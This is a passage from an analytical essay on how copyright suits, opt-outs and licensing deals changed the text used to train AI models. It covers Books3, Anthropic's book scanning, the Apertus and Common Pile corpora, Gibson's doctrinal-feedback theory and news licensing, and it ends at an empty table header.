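Court records from the Anthropic case explain, partly in the company's own words, why it changed its data sources. Most other changes can be observed only from outside, as when a dataset goes offline, a website blocks a crawler, or researchers publish a corpus with stricter rules. Only some of these changes have an obvious legal cause, and their effect on model quality ranges from none to a serious loss.

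### Books3 and other withdrawn books

The site hosting Books3, the pirated book collection inside the Pile, removed it in August 2023 after a takedown notice from Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group that works for publishers. US law normally shields a host from damages if it promptly removes infringing files after such a notice. The rest of the Pile later went offline too, which *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) attributes to takedowns. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes the Pile's replacement, the Common Pile, as entirely public-domain or openly licensed text.

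The takedown was directly linked to copyright law, although no court had yet ruled on generative AI training. It stopped distribution of the Pile, but people who had already downloaded the dataset could still use it. Kandpal and colleagues, for example, trained a comparison model on it for their 2025 paper. The takedown also didn't remove what existing models had learned from Books3.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on two book collections called Books1 and Books2, then deleted both in 2022, about a year before authors sued. In the New York litigation, its lawyers first said it had stopped using them and later argued that its reasons for deleting them were privileged legal communications. The privilege claim suggests that lawyers were involved in the deletion, but it doesn't prove a legal motive. Anthropic, by contrast, kept its pirated library until the settlement required it to destroy the files.

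Modern books are hard to replace with public-domain or openly licensed ones. The books in the Common Pile are mostly from before 1929, plus some open-access academic titles, so a model trained on it gets plenty of Dickens but almost no novels from the past ninety years. Standard benchmarks include few questions about recent fiction, so this gap would barely affect scores.

### Buying, cutting up and scanning

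Anthropic replaced pirated files with millions of print books, many of them second-hand. Its contractors stripped off the bindings, cut the pages to size and scanned each book into a file of page images with machine-readable text. Loose pages scan faster than bound ones, and discarding the pages after scanning helped Anthropic's fair use defence.

Anthropic's switch from pirated files to purchased and scanned books is more firmly tied to law than any other change. Its internal documents confirm that it had legal worries, and it already had millions of free books, so it had little other reason to buy more except to fill gaps. The switch barely affected the quality of the data, because a scanned paperback contains the same words as a pirated file, apart from scanning errors.

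Judge Alsup held that a developer could train on a book it had bought. Music sampling differs here, because buying a Funkadelic record never gave a producer the right to sample it.

### More websites turn crawlers away

Website owners have reduced the supply of training data without going to court. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers that audits AI datasets, tracked what robots.txt files allowed crawlers to collect. By April 2024, these files had put 5–7% of the tokens in three major web collections off limits, according to *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025). In one of these collections, C4, the Initiative found that the files restricted more than 28% of the tokens from the most important and actively maintained sites. It also found that websites' terms of service restricted 45% of C4.

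Fan and colleagues later used robots.txt files from January 2025 to identify sites that blocked AI crawlers. Removing those sites from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, cut 8% of its tokens. The two audits cover different collections, so the higher figure may not reflect a real increase. Most of the removed pages came from sites that published news, science and technology, or health information.

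The timing of the blocking does not suggest that a ruling caused it. Some of the 20 largest sites affected had blocked ByteDance's crawler by 2021. OpenAI's crawler began to appear on their blocklists in mid-2023, months before *The New York Times* sued, and by mid-2024 the sites were blocking more of the big technology companies. Publishers had seen what ChatGPT could do and could block OpenAI's crawler by name. In Europe, at least, the law gave these lists legal consequences, because Article 4 withdraws the data-mining exception once an owner has reserved a work.

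An opt-out also won't keep out pages that were archived earlier unless the developer checks for it before training. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt when it visits a page, but its archive goes back to 2008. If a newspaper blocked crawlers in 2023, the older snapshots still contain years of its articles, and a developer who downloads them won't see that the newspaper has since opted out.

Even a strict filter misses some of the text. Fan and colleagues searched for passages of 50 consecutive tokens from *New York Times* articles and found them in 0.354% of documents before filtering and 0.267% afterwards. Many of the surviving passages came from sites that had republished the articles.

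Checking robots.txt may also miss some valid opt-outs. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper et al., 2026), which describes a Dutch project to collect lawful training text, notes that EU law accepts any machine-readable opt-out and that no available crawler can recognise every form with an acceptable error rate. The project therefore did not rely on Common Crawl's compliance with robots.txt and kept only web pages that carry an open licence.

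### What respecting opt-outs costs

Fan and colleagues tested how much performance a model loses when its developer respects opt-outs. They trained small models, with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights), on 100 billion tokens each. One was trained on all of FineWeb-Edu and another on the version without the opted-out sites. Across ten general-knowledge and reasoning tests, the first averaged 42.5% and the second 42.8%.

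The filtered model's small lead comes from a single test, WinoGrande, on which it scored 57.5% against the unfiltered model's 52.2%. Without that test, the unfiltered model would lead by 0.3 points. Both leads are too small to matter. The filtered model did noticeably worse at handling facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting false claims written to fool language models.

Excluding 1,158 news sites as well, whether or not they had opted out, removed another 4% of the tokens. The average was 42.6%, and scores on recent events and political claims didn't fall, probably because other sites repeat the news. This weakens publishers' claim that their journalism is indispensable to AI, but it may only mean that developers can get the facts from others who copied them.

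To test individual subjects, the researchers took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of filtered text. They then trained it on another 100 billion tokens, either of filtered text alone or with the opted-out sites from one subject added back.

| Subject added back | Test | Filtered text only | With opted-out sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News | Questions on Reuters articles | 65.1% | 64.6% |
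| News | Facts that change over time | 52.8% | 54.1% |
| Medicine | Questions on biomedical research | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| Medicine | Public health and science claims | 44.5% | 46.9% |
| Mathematics and science | School and college science | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Medicine was the only field in which both test scores rose by more than their usual fluctuation. This is plausible because a few large publishers hold much of the detailed medical writing, and other websites are less likely to repeat it than they are to repeat news. But the gains were only about two points, and adding the medical sites back did not improve the biomedical score in a shorter run totaling 100 billion tokens.

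The filtered model also memorised less of *The New York Times*. It reproduced slightly shorter stretches of articles when given their openings, and it correctly answered 27.5% of 1,000 factual questions about them, compared with 28.9% for the unfiltered model. With 1,000 questions, that 1.4-point difference could easily be chance, though the researchers interpreted it as lost knowledge.

These experiments tested small models trained without 8% of the text. A larger model can learn more of this kind of rare, specialist detail, so it may lose more when that detail disappears. If republishers also began to block crawlers, facts that now remain in training sets through copies would become scarcer.

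### Apertus and opt-outs applied to the past

Apertus is the largest published attempt to respect opt-outs retroactively. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre CSCS built the models, which have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. According to *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the team downloaded the robots.txt files, as of January 2025, of the million English and million non-English web domains that contributed the most text. If a site's file blocked AI crawlers, the team removed everything collected from that site between 2013 and 2024. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens. The team treated sites without an available robots.txt file as not having opted out.

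It is unclear whether the law requires developers to honor opt-outs added after they collected a work. The Hamburg appeals court judged LAION's copying by whether software could read the opt-out in 2021, when the copy was made, which suggests that a later opt-out does not make an old copy unlawful. But every new training run makes fresh copies, and an owner could argue that an opt-out in force at the time of the run applies to those copies.

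The team also made the model less likely to reproduce its training data. Using the Goldfish objective, they skipped about 2% of the tokens when adjusting the model's weights, so the model never learned a passage in full. In the team's tests, this largely prevented word-for-word recall, even of passages that appeared 128 times in the data. That reduces the risk of a claim like the one over song lyrics in Munich.

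Apertus matched comparable models on some tests and fell well behind on others. Before training to follow instructions, the 70-billion-parameter version averaged 67.5% on general language understanding, against 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, Apertus scored 65.2%, Llama 75.9% and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 83.3%. After instruction training, Apertus solved 73% of the problems in a coding test, while Llama 3.3 solved 96%.

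The opt-outs probably explain little of this gap, since Fan and colleagues found almost no general loss from the same 8% cut. About 40% of Apertus's training text was in languages other than English, and the text covered 1,811 languages in all. The Apertus team also skipped a kind of reinforcement learning that most of its rivals had used to improve at mathematics and coding. OLMo 2, another model with fully public data, scored 71.9% on MMLU with fewer than half as many parameters as Apertus, so publishing the data can't be the main cause of the gap either.

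CSCS (2026) announced Apertus 1.5 on 24 July. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the new version keeps the retroactive opt-outs and adds images and audio. The 8-billion-parameter model followed instructions better than every model they compared it with, including models whose developers publish the weights but not the data. They say, however, that fully open models as a group trail those rivals.

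The new version also shows how hard it is to withdraw a work later. According to the model's page, Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the team tries to handle data-protection deletion requests by updating its data filters and releasing new weights at least twice a year. But the team made version 1.5 by continuing to train version 1.0, adding 4 trillion tokens to the original 15 trillion for the smaller model. The weights therefore still carry whatever the first run learned from a work, even if an updated filter keeps that work out of the new data.

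### Training only on open text

Leaving out sites that object is a weaker standard than including only works whose owners agreed to reuse. Much of Apertus's text comes from the FineWeb collections, which have an open licence. Kandpal and colleagues point out that this kind of licence covers the collection, while the writers of the individual pages still hold their copyrights.

The Common Pile includes only public-domain works and works under licences that allow anyone to use, change and share them for any purpose. This rule excludes licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation, but allows Wikipedia's Creative Commons licence, which requires people who adapt a text to share the result on the same terms. The greatest difficulty was "license laundering", in which someone who doesn't own a work reposts it with a free licence, and the researchers left out several popular sources because of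 it. For web pages, a program searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons notices. The researchers then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand, because a notice may apply to only one photograph on a page.

The dataset contained 7.6 terabytes from 30 sources, including scientific papers, patents, court decisions, computer code and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. Removing duplicates, junk and poor code reduced it to 1.8 terabytes, mostly because the code shrank from 4.8 terabytes to 0.26.

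Kandpal and colleagues compared their collection with others by training identical small models on 28 billion tokens from each and averaging each model's scores on seven tests of knowledge and common sense.

| Collection | Size | What it admits | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL3M | 3 TB | Open licences without a share-alike condition; nearly all government documents | 36.2% |
| Common Corpus | 7.4 TB | Open licences and public domain, in many languages; no licence record for every document | 37.6% |
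| The Pile | 0.8 TB | 22 sources, some unlicensed | 39.6% |
| Common Pile, filtered | 1.8 TB | Open licences and public domain, mostly English | 40.8% |
| FineWeb | Not listed | Ordinary web pages, filtered for quality | 43.7% |

Strict licensing rules alone do not determine a dataset's quality. The filtered Common Pile scored higher than the Pile, and the gap between the best and worst openly licensed collections was larger than the gap between the best of them and FineWeb. Common Corpus is at a disadvantage in an English test because much of it is in other languages.

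The researchers also trained two full 7-billion-parameter models, both called Comma, on the Common Pile. The table compares them with models of about the same size. HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the sensible ending to an everyday scene, and HumanEval tests coding.

| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval | Average of 11 tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
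| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 34.8% | 76.2% | 19.9% | 53.4% |
| Comma | 1 trillion | 42.4% | 62.6% | 36.5% | 54.7% |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 45.8% | 76.2% | 26.1% | 55.8% |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 49.8% | 64.4% | 44.2% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 48.5% | 74.1% | 43.1% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 77.0% | 77.0% | 94.5% | 71.3% |

Two coding tests raise Comma's average score. Without them, Llama 1 would lead the Comma model with the smaller training budget by about one point. The openly licensed text covers science and code well but everyday life poorly, because few people put an open licence on their hobby blogs, tutorials and sports commentary. The HellaSwag test draws heavily on that kind of writing.

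The comparison with Qwen3 is not a fair test of data quality, since that model was trained on 36 times as many tokens as the smaller Comma, but it does show the shortage of open text. At the ratio of bytes to tokens in Comma's training, the filtered Common Pile's 1.8 terabytes is about 460 billion tokens. The one-trillion-token training run repeated the better sources up to six times, and the two-trillion-token run went through that whole mixture twice. A developer who wanted 36 trillion tokens would need nearly 80 times as much text as the filtered Common Pile contains. About half of the collection dates from 2020 or later, so the supply is growing, but far too slowly to close that gap.

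Apart from Qwen3, all the 7-billion-parameter models in the table that were trained on unlicensed text date from 2023 and early 2024. Comma therefore showed that a developer could match the previous generation of small models using open text. It provides little evidence about current frontier models, which no one has tried to reproduce on such data.

The GPT-NL Public Corpus, published in April 2026, applies a stricter rule and excludes texts with share-alike conditions, including Wikipedia. Van Oort and colleagues reason that a court might treat a model as an adaptation of its training data, and a share-alike text could then oblige them to release the whole model on the same terms. They accept code under only four common types of licence. The corpus has about 520 billion tokens, of which 36 billion are Dutch text that no other training corpus contains. The project also trains its model on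 private data licensed for the purpose.

Copyright is a stated reason for these corpora's rules, so their link to law is clear. But universities, non-profits and public institutes did most of the work, and they had their own reasons to want data they could publish. The corpora are therefore weak evidence of what a commercial developer does when a court rules against a competitor.

### Rewritten text and interpolation

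A developer can have a language model rewrite documents or compose new ones, and the industry calls the result synthetic data. Some music producers did something similar when clearing samples became expensive, having musicians replay a passage instead of sampling the recording.

The GPT-NL team excluded Wikipedia and turned to Wikidata, a free database of facts such as "Willem-Alexander – noble title – Prince of Orange". A program converted these entries into Dutch sentences, and Phi-4, a Microsoft language model, rewrote them to be less repetitive. The team accepted synthetic text only if every fact in it came from a source they were allowed to use. They rejected text, such as encyclopedia paragraphs, that a model had written from a prompt alone, because nobody could trace the source of its content.

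Kandpal and colleagues were stricter and left out all text written by language models, because courts have not settled whether anyone may put an open licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed works. Phi-4's open licence doesn't resolve this, since it covers the model and not the texts it was trained on. GPT-NL also machine-translated YouTube transcripts from a collection that the Common Pile team had rejected over doubts about its licences, and translation doesn't remove any licensing problems in the originals.

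Interpolation, which means re-recording part of a song instead of sampling it, avoids one of a record's two copyrights. A news article has only one, so a developer gains nothing by rewriting it unless the new version leaves out all the protected expression. A fresh account of the facts is lawful, but a close paraphrase may infringe. In *Ross*, the nearest decided case, the contractor's questions were newly written but still followed the headnotes too closely. Judge Stein's refusal to dismiss the claim over ChatGPT's summaries supports the same conclusion.

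A developer that trains only on a paraphrase of a pirated novel has still downloaded the pirated original. If the developer instead has a model write new stories, the legal question is how that model was trained. Under Alsup's reasoning, stories from a model trained on lawfully bought books would not infringe if they copied none of those books. Under the Munich court's reasoning, any output that repeated a memorised text would infringe, and training the next model on that output could lead to further infringement.

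Text from a model trained on protected works is on firmer legal ground only if it repeats no protected expression and the developer had a right to use whatever the model was given to rewrite. It is also harder for copyright owners to recognise their work in such text. As with a well-disguised music sample, this makes a lawsuit less likely but does not make the use lawful.

### Customers' messages and commissioned writing

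Developers can also train on what customers type. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train on consumers' chats unless they opted out. It had previously left most of those chats out of training. The announcement came two days after its settlement with the authors became public, but such a policy takes longer than that to prepare, and the company said it wanted better models. Terms of service can give a developer permission to use what a customer wrote, but not a newspaper article the customer pasted into the chat, because the customer doesn't own the article.

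Developers can be surest of their rights to commissioned writing, since a contract can transfer or license those rights before the writing begins. However, Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote a typical pretraining set, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. Commissioned work therefore can't replace a web crawl, but it suits the later stages of training, where a few thousand expert answers can change how a model behaves. Paid deals for existing archives cost more than crawling the web and less than commissioning new work.

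### Reasons that have nothing to do with copyright

Developers would have changed their training sets even if nobody had sued. To improve their models, they already discard most of what they collect. In the first stages of Apertus's training, the team kept only the best third of its web text in the 20 most common languages, which removed far more than the opt-outs did. When a developer's web data shrinks, quality filtering is therefore a more likely cause than copyright. Copyright is the more likely reason for removing books, since they are among the best-written text available and a developer with no legal worries would be unlikely to delete them.

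Reinforcement learning has also changed what developers need. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks and a program or another model scores the results, so the developer needs problems with checkable answers more than prose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), an annual scoring of how much AI companies disclose, notes that such methods have drawn attention away from web text while copyright suits advance. Both developments encourage this shift, but companies disclose too little about their data for outsiders to tell how much each one contributed. The technical benefits alone seem enough to explain it, since reinforcement learning brought large gains in mathematics and coding that more web pages had not.

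Careful developers also search training data for test questions and delete them, because a model can otherwise score well by remembering the answers, a problem called contamination. This can remove web pages that a copyright filter would also have removed, and a published token count doesn't show why text was removed.

Privacy law overlaps with copyright. The Apertus team replaced email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers with markers, and the GPT-NL team deleted Wikidata entries about people who have no Wikipedia page. A deletion request may rest on both laws. For example, a European novelist who asks a developer to remove her memoir can object to both the copying and the personal details in it. The developer has to change the same filter either way.

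## Licensing markets and their effect on later rulings

Some developers pay for text instead of doing without it, and their payments can affect how courts rule on other developers. The market factor in fair use covers lost licence fees, so a judge who sees many companies buying training licences may conclude that a company training without one is losing the owner a sale.

### Gibson's feedback loop

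The law professor James Gibson (2007), in *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law*, called this process "doctrinal feedback" and explained it with an invented example. In the first year, someone wants to use a small part of a protected work in a new one. He has an 80% chance of winning on fair use but buys a licence anyway, because losing could mean heavy damages and an order to stop the project. Others do the same, and by the third year owners have a regular business selling such licences. In the fourth year, without any new legislation or court ruling, someone who copies without paying has only about a 20% chance of winning, because unlicensed copying now takes income from that business.

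Suppose, for illustration, that losing a copyright case would cost a developer $1 million. If the chance of losing rises from 20% to 80%, the expected loss rises from $200,000 to $800,000, and the copyright owner can charge about four times as much for the same permission.

Artists often license material because someone else is cautious. Film distributors want insurance, and insurers consider how likely a claim is, whatever its merits. Gibson cites a documentary that reportedly cost $218 to make but needed another $230,000 in licence fees before a distributor would take it.

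One person who refuses to buy a licence can do little to stop a licensing market from influencing later rulings. In the 1990s, US publishers persuaded enough copy shops to pay for the articles in university course packs to create a market, then used that market to win a case against a shop that had refused. A dissenting judge objected that publishers with no right to a fee should not be able to justify charging one by pointing to the fees they already collect. Courts also get a skewed view of what is customary, because people who copy without permission tend to keep quiet about it while owners advertise their licences.

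Gibson expected the loop to be strongest where copying is easy to detect and the copier has plenty of money and large upfront costs. He expected it to be weaker where copying is hidden, as in software, because companies rarely publish their source code. AI developers have the money and the upfront costs, but outsiders can seldom see what they copied for training.

### The circularity objection

The circularity objection that Judge Chhabria raised in *Kadrey* long predates AI. Unlicensed copying deprives a copyright owner of a licensing fee only if the owner had a right to charge one, which is what the court is trying to decide.

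Courts usually say they count only licensing markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed", a phrase from a 1994 appeals court decision about photocopying scientific articles. This test excludes fanciful markets, but it helps less with a new technology because nobody yet knows which markets are reasonable.

Economists argue that fair use exists for cases where bargaining would cost too much, as when a reviewer wants to quote two lines. On this view, if people regularly buy licences for some use, bargaining evidently works, and this reason for allowing copying without permission no longer applies. But a sale doesn't prove that the buyer needed the licence. The buyer may have paid to avoid a lawsuit, or to get something else in the same contract, such as a live news feed.

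Gibson would have judges keep the licensing evidence but ask why the licences exist. They would give less weight to a market in which buyers copy fragments into new works, have a lot of money at stake or face pressure from distributors, because fear of lawsuits probably explains many of the purchases. They would give more weight to a market in which users take whole works and add little. This test gives a mixed result for AI developers, who have a lot of money at stake but copy whole books and articles. Judges would still have to decide how much a model adds, and they disagree about that.

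### Music went through half the loop

Music sampling is a good example of the first half of Gibson's loop, in which people take licences they don't need. He cites research showing that record companies demand and pay for such licences, and labels kept getting permission for samples that the Ninth Circuit would have allowed without it.

Music sampling cases in which licensing markets changed a later ruling are hard to find. The court decided *Bridgeport* on the wording of the statute, not on fair use. The rule that excuses trivial copying does not depend on licensing markets, as Gibson notes, so clearance could not have eroded it in the way he describes. In *Salsoul*, the Ninth Circuit made the law more lenient after about 25 years of routine clearance. Drake later won on fair use even though nearly everyone in the industry pays for samples. *Campbell* might have tested whether a licensing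 market affects fair use, but the parties settled before anyone produced evidence about such a market.

In music, sample clearance seems to have taken the place of court rulings more than it changed the law. Labels paid whether or not a court would have required it, few fair use cases reached judgment, and producers had little precedent to rely on. For a producer whose label insisted on clearance, this was much the same as losing the right to fair use.

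### Ross skipped the first step

AI cases show more clearly how licensing markets affect later rulings. The District of Delaware recorded that Ross asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to train on Westlaw's content, and that Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. At the appeal hearing, Thomson Reuters argued that Ross's later payment to a contractor was evidence of a potential market, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross answered that no one else had ever used headnotes to train AI.

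In a brief against Ross, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity told the court that a licensing market for training data was already established. The coalition thus used licences that other companies had bought as an argument against Ross, which had been unable to buy one.

The burden of proof matters as much as the number of licences. JD Supra's *What Thomson Reuters v. Ross Does and Doesn’t Say About Fair Use* describes how Judge Bibas treated the existence of a training market as a question of fact in 2023, but ruled against Ross in 2025 because it had not produced enough evidence that no potential market existed. A defendant can rarely prove that a market will never develop, so under this approach an owner hardly needs to have sold a licence. The Third Circuit did not require a past sale either.

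Because Ross also competed directly with Westlaw, the case does not show that a market for training data decides the outcome. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use.

In California, Judges Alsup and Chhabria declined to count lost fees for AI training licences as market harm in their fair use rulings. Judge Alsup accepted that a market for training licences might develop, but held that copyright law does not entitle authors to it. If other courts follow the two judges, buying more licences will not weaken developers' fair use defence.

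The U.S. Copyright Office sided with owners in its May 2025 report, but only where licences are available for the kind of work a developer needs. In those cases, the Office said, training without a licence should count against fair use. If the barriers to licensing are insurmountable, there is no working market to harm, and the market factor may favour the developer. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) read the report as a strong endorsement of voluntary licensing. R Street Institute's *Copyright, AI Training, and Innovation* calls counting lost licensing opportunities an unwarranted expansion of the market factor.

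The Office's approach would make Gibson's loop official policy, one type of work at a time. It would favour owners who can organise quickly. Developers can license most commercial recordings because a few companies control them, but they can't license all the world's hobby blogs. The approach would also give owners a reason to sell early licences cheaply, since each sale brings in money and is evidence that a licensing market exists. Developers have a reason to avoid early licences, but each needs data now and would gain little by holding out alone.

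Copyright owners can also cite licensing talks as evidence that a developer knew it needed permission. CNN sued the AI search company Perplexity in May 2026 after such talks failed, and said they meant that Perplexity "knew that it was not permitted" to use its content. Judge Duffy drew much the same inference from a letter seeking permission for Biz Markie to sample a song. The Supreme Court's footnote in *Campbell* is a good answer to both, since it recognizes that a request for permission may simply be an effort to avoid litigation.

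### What developers buy

The best-documented deals involve news. Most of the terms below come from Press Gazette's running list, *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026). HarperCollins's terms are those that publishers reported in 2024.

| Seller | Buyer | Reported price | Reported use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News Corp | OpenAI | Over $250 million in five years | Not specified in Press Gazette's list |
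| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years | Archive and new articles in Meta's AI tools |
| *The New York Times* | Amazon | $20–25 million a year | Training, plus summaries and excerpts in Alexa |
| Reach (UK newspapers) | Amazon | Depends on use | Amazon's Nova model and Alexa's answers |
| *Le Monde* | Perplexity | Undisclosed | Answers with links, but no training |
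| HarperCollins | Unnamed company | $5,000 per title for three years | Training |

News Corp's two contracts are unusually large. In 2024, OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations $1 million to $5 million a year, and the magazine publisher Future described its OpenAI deal as "not financially material".

Academic publishers license their content to AI developers in bulk, and Wiley reported $40 million in AI licensing revenue for the year to April 2025. Shutterstock, an image agency, earned $104 million from AI licensing in 2023. The record companies that settled with Suno and Udio did not disclose the amounts.

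Rob Kelly, who had logged 99 AI licensing deals by September 2026, said on the podcast behind The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) that the deals are less and less about training. Developers now mostly want fresh articles for a chatbot to look up and summarise. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, reports that Anthropic long relied on fair use while its rivals paid, and that its first deal with a news publisher was with the Associated Press. He links Anthropic's change of approach to election night, when a chatbot needs results that no training set contains.

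Gibson's theory suggests one reason for the change. Copying is visible when a chatbot names and links to an article, but hidden when it happens in training. Two other factors may also explain the change. A developer needs new articles every day but can copy an archive once, and the California rulings had made training without a licence look safer. The contracts alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

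Under the market factor, a licence to quote current news is little evidence of whether anyone buys training rights. Any simple count of AI licences would include *Le Monde*'s agreement with Perplexity, which excludes training, so a judge who wants to know whether a training market exists has to read the contracts.

### What the contracts keep secret

Few people outside the two companies can read a licensing contract. Press releases usually name the buyer and describe the product that will show the articles, but they rarely specify which articles the buyer receives, which models will train on them, or whether the fee also settles claims over earlier copying. When Reuters signed with Meta, it said the terms were confidential. Even the existence of a deal can be kept secret. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports that Condé Nast's former chief executive disclosed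 the Meta deal. *Pay Us for Our Content* (White, 2026) links to a report that the European newspaper group Mediahuis secretly agreed a €40 million deal with Google.

Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a tracker on a public relations site, lists more than 40 deals and warns that both parties have confirmed only a minority of them. Most of the listed prices therefore come from leaks or from one side, and a seller has reason to let a high figure circulate. Secrecy also means that smaller publishers negotiate without knowing what others received.

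A licence proves that a developer had lawful access to the seller's work from a certain date, but it does not rule out that the developer used the work before then.

### Licence terms in robots.txt

Most websites are too small to negotiate with AI developers. Really Simple Licensing, a standard launched in September 2025 with support from Reddit, Yahoo and Medium, lets them post terms instead. The site adds a line to its robots.txt file that points to a machine-readable licence. The licence can allow free use, require credit, or set a price for each crawl or for each answer that draws on the page. Two months earlier, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, had begun testing a way for its customers to charge crawlers.

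Crawlers can ignore a website's price file unless the site or a company like Cloudflare blocks them. But the file may have legal effects even if nobody buys a license. In Europe, it could serve as the machine-readable opt-out that Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive requires. In the United States, copyright owners could cite thousands of posted price lists as evidence that a licensing market is "likely to be developed". Courts should be wary of this evidence, since publishing a price is free and shows only that the owner would like to be paid.

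### Who gains from the licensing market

Companies that own large catalogues benefit most clearly from licensing. They can negotiate once for thousands of works and can afford to sue, so many both license and sue. News Corp licenses to OpenAI and is suing Perplexity. According to Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025), Condé Nast, *The Atlantic* and Politico all had commercial deals with OpenAI while suing its smaller rival Cohere.

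Size also matters among publishers. An interviewee in the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies* observes that OpenAI seems to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. Another complains that a fragmented industry faces "a handful of players with endless resources". Independent musicians had a similar disadvantage in sample clearance.

Licences cost large developers money but may protect them from competitors. News Corp's contract with OpenAI averages about $50 million a year, or roughly nine hours of Anthropic's revenue at its May 2026 rate. A start-up or a university could not afford many such contracts. If courts come to treat training without a licence as infringement, the companies that can already afford licences will face fewer rivals.

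Thomson Reuters refused to sell Ross a licence, and Ross is now defunct. Some newer legal technology companies supported Ross in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025). A copyright owner that develops its own AI has little reason to license its work to a rival, and the rival's lack of a licence can then count against it under the market factor of fair use, even if it tried to buy one.

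Developers that publish their models and data face a further obstacle, because an ordinary licence doesn't allow them to pass the text on. Publishing only the model can also conflict with a licence. For example, a company can enforce HarperCollins's limit on extracts by filtering its own chatbot's output, but it can no longer control the filter once anyone can download the weights.

A few small companies benefit from licensing. ProRata, which runs an AI search engine called Gist, advertises answers built entirely on licensed content from more than 500 publications and gives publishers half the revenue from answers that use their work. Licensing suits a search product, which needs only a limited supply of current articles, but it would be much harder to assemble the trillions of tokens for a general model this way.

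The evidence on whether licensing concentrates the AI industry is indirect. It shows that large firms can bear licensing costs more easily than small ones, but not that licensing has driven any particular developer out of business. Computing costs also keep small firms from building frontier models, and might do so even if all text were free.

Individual authors benefit least reliably from licensing, because the person who wrote a work often doesn't own the right to license it. HarperCollins let its authors choose whether to join its AI deal, and those who accepted could receive $2,500 per title. When Taylor & Francis sold Microsoft access to its academic books and journals in 2024, some of its authors complained that nobody had asked them. Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year for access to posts that its users wrote without pay. In music, Clyde Stubblefield played the drum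 break on James Brown's "Funky Drummer", one of the most sampled recordings, but he owned neither the song's copyright nor the recording's and received no royalties from the samples.

### Collective and compulsory licences

A collective licence lets a developer deal with one body that represents many copyright owners. Songwriters have used such bodies for a century to collect royalties from radio stations and concert halls. Sweden's STIM began offering an AI licence for music in 2025, and Germany's GEMA has proposed charging providers of music generators 30% of their net income.

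News publishers are also trying collective licensing. Guaglione (2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*) reports that Yahoo was the first to take a licence from the Internet Licensing Collective, which pays publishers for content used in AI search. According to an extract published by Deck (2026) at Nieman Lab, payments depend on how an AI product uses an article and whether it credits the publisher. A publisher may earn less from an article used to check a fact than from one used more prominently.

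Collectives reduce the cost of finding owners and give small owners a chance of being paid. But they set a common price for works that would otherwise compete, which raises antitrust concerns. The two largest American songwriters' societies, ASCAP and BMI, have operated under court-supervised antitrust settlements since 1941. An ordinary collective also covers only its members, so a developer that pays can still be sued by an owner who never joined.

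Extended collective licensing lets a representative body license the works of non-members too, though they can usually opt out. According to McDermott's *US Copyright Office Issues Report Addressing Use of Copyrighted Material*, the Copyright Office discussed it as a remedy where voluntary markets fail but recommended letting the market develop first.

A compulsory licence, like the American one for cover versions, goes further by taking away the owner's right to refuse. It would have let Ross train on headnotes and prevented the refusals that could stop a sampled record from being released. It would also remove the threat of huge damages that starts Gibson's loop.

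Gibson has reservations about such schemes. Judges who can order a modest fee may do so in cases the user would once have won outright, so the right to copy for free could shrink faster. Under a single rate, a poor documentary maker could also pay as much as a film studio. A royalty based on revenue would avoid this problem for AI start-ups and universities that give their models away.

In the United States, both copyright owners and supporters of broad fair use have objected to compulsory licensing. Many owners want to be able to refuse a licence or charge more than a government would. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025) reported that Re:Create, a coalition that favours broad fair use, agreed with the Copyright Office that no compulsory licence was needed. If training is already lawful, a compulsory fee would make developers pay for something they can do for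 free.

In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed letting developers train on any work they can lawfully access, in return for royalties that a central body would collect and distribute. Copyright owners could not opt out. The royalties would be difficult to divide because nobody can reliably measure how much one work contributed to a model. Equal payments would be very small. If a fund of $1 billion a year were divided among two billion documents, about as many as Google used for its 2022 model, each document would earn 50 cents a year.

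## Why developers stopped naming their sources

Dividing a royalty fund fairly would require a list of the works in each training set, but the largest developers no longer publish even the names of their datasets. A few years ago, several of them did. No law required this, but researchers expected a paper about a new model to describe its data.

### From a table of datasets to "a proprietary mix"

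| Model | Date | What the developer published about the data | Sources it named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
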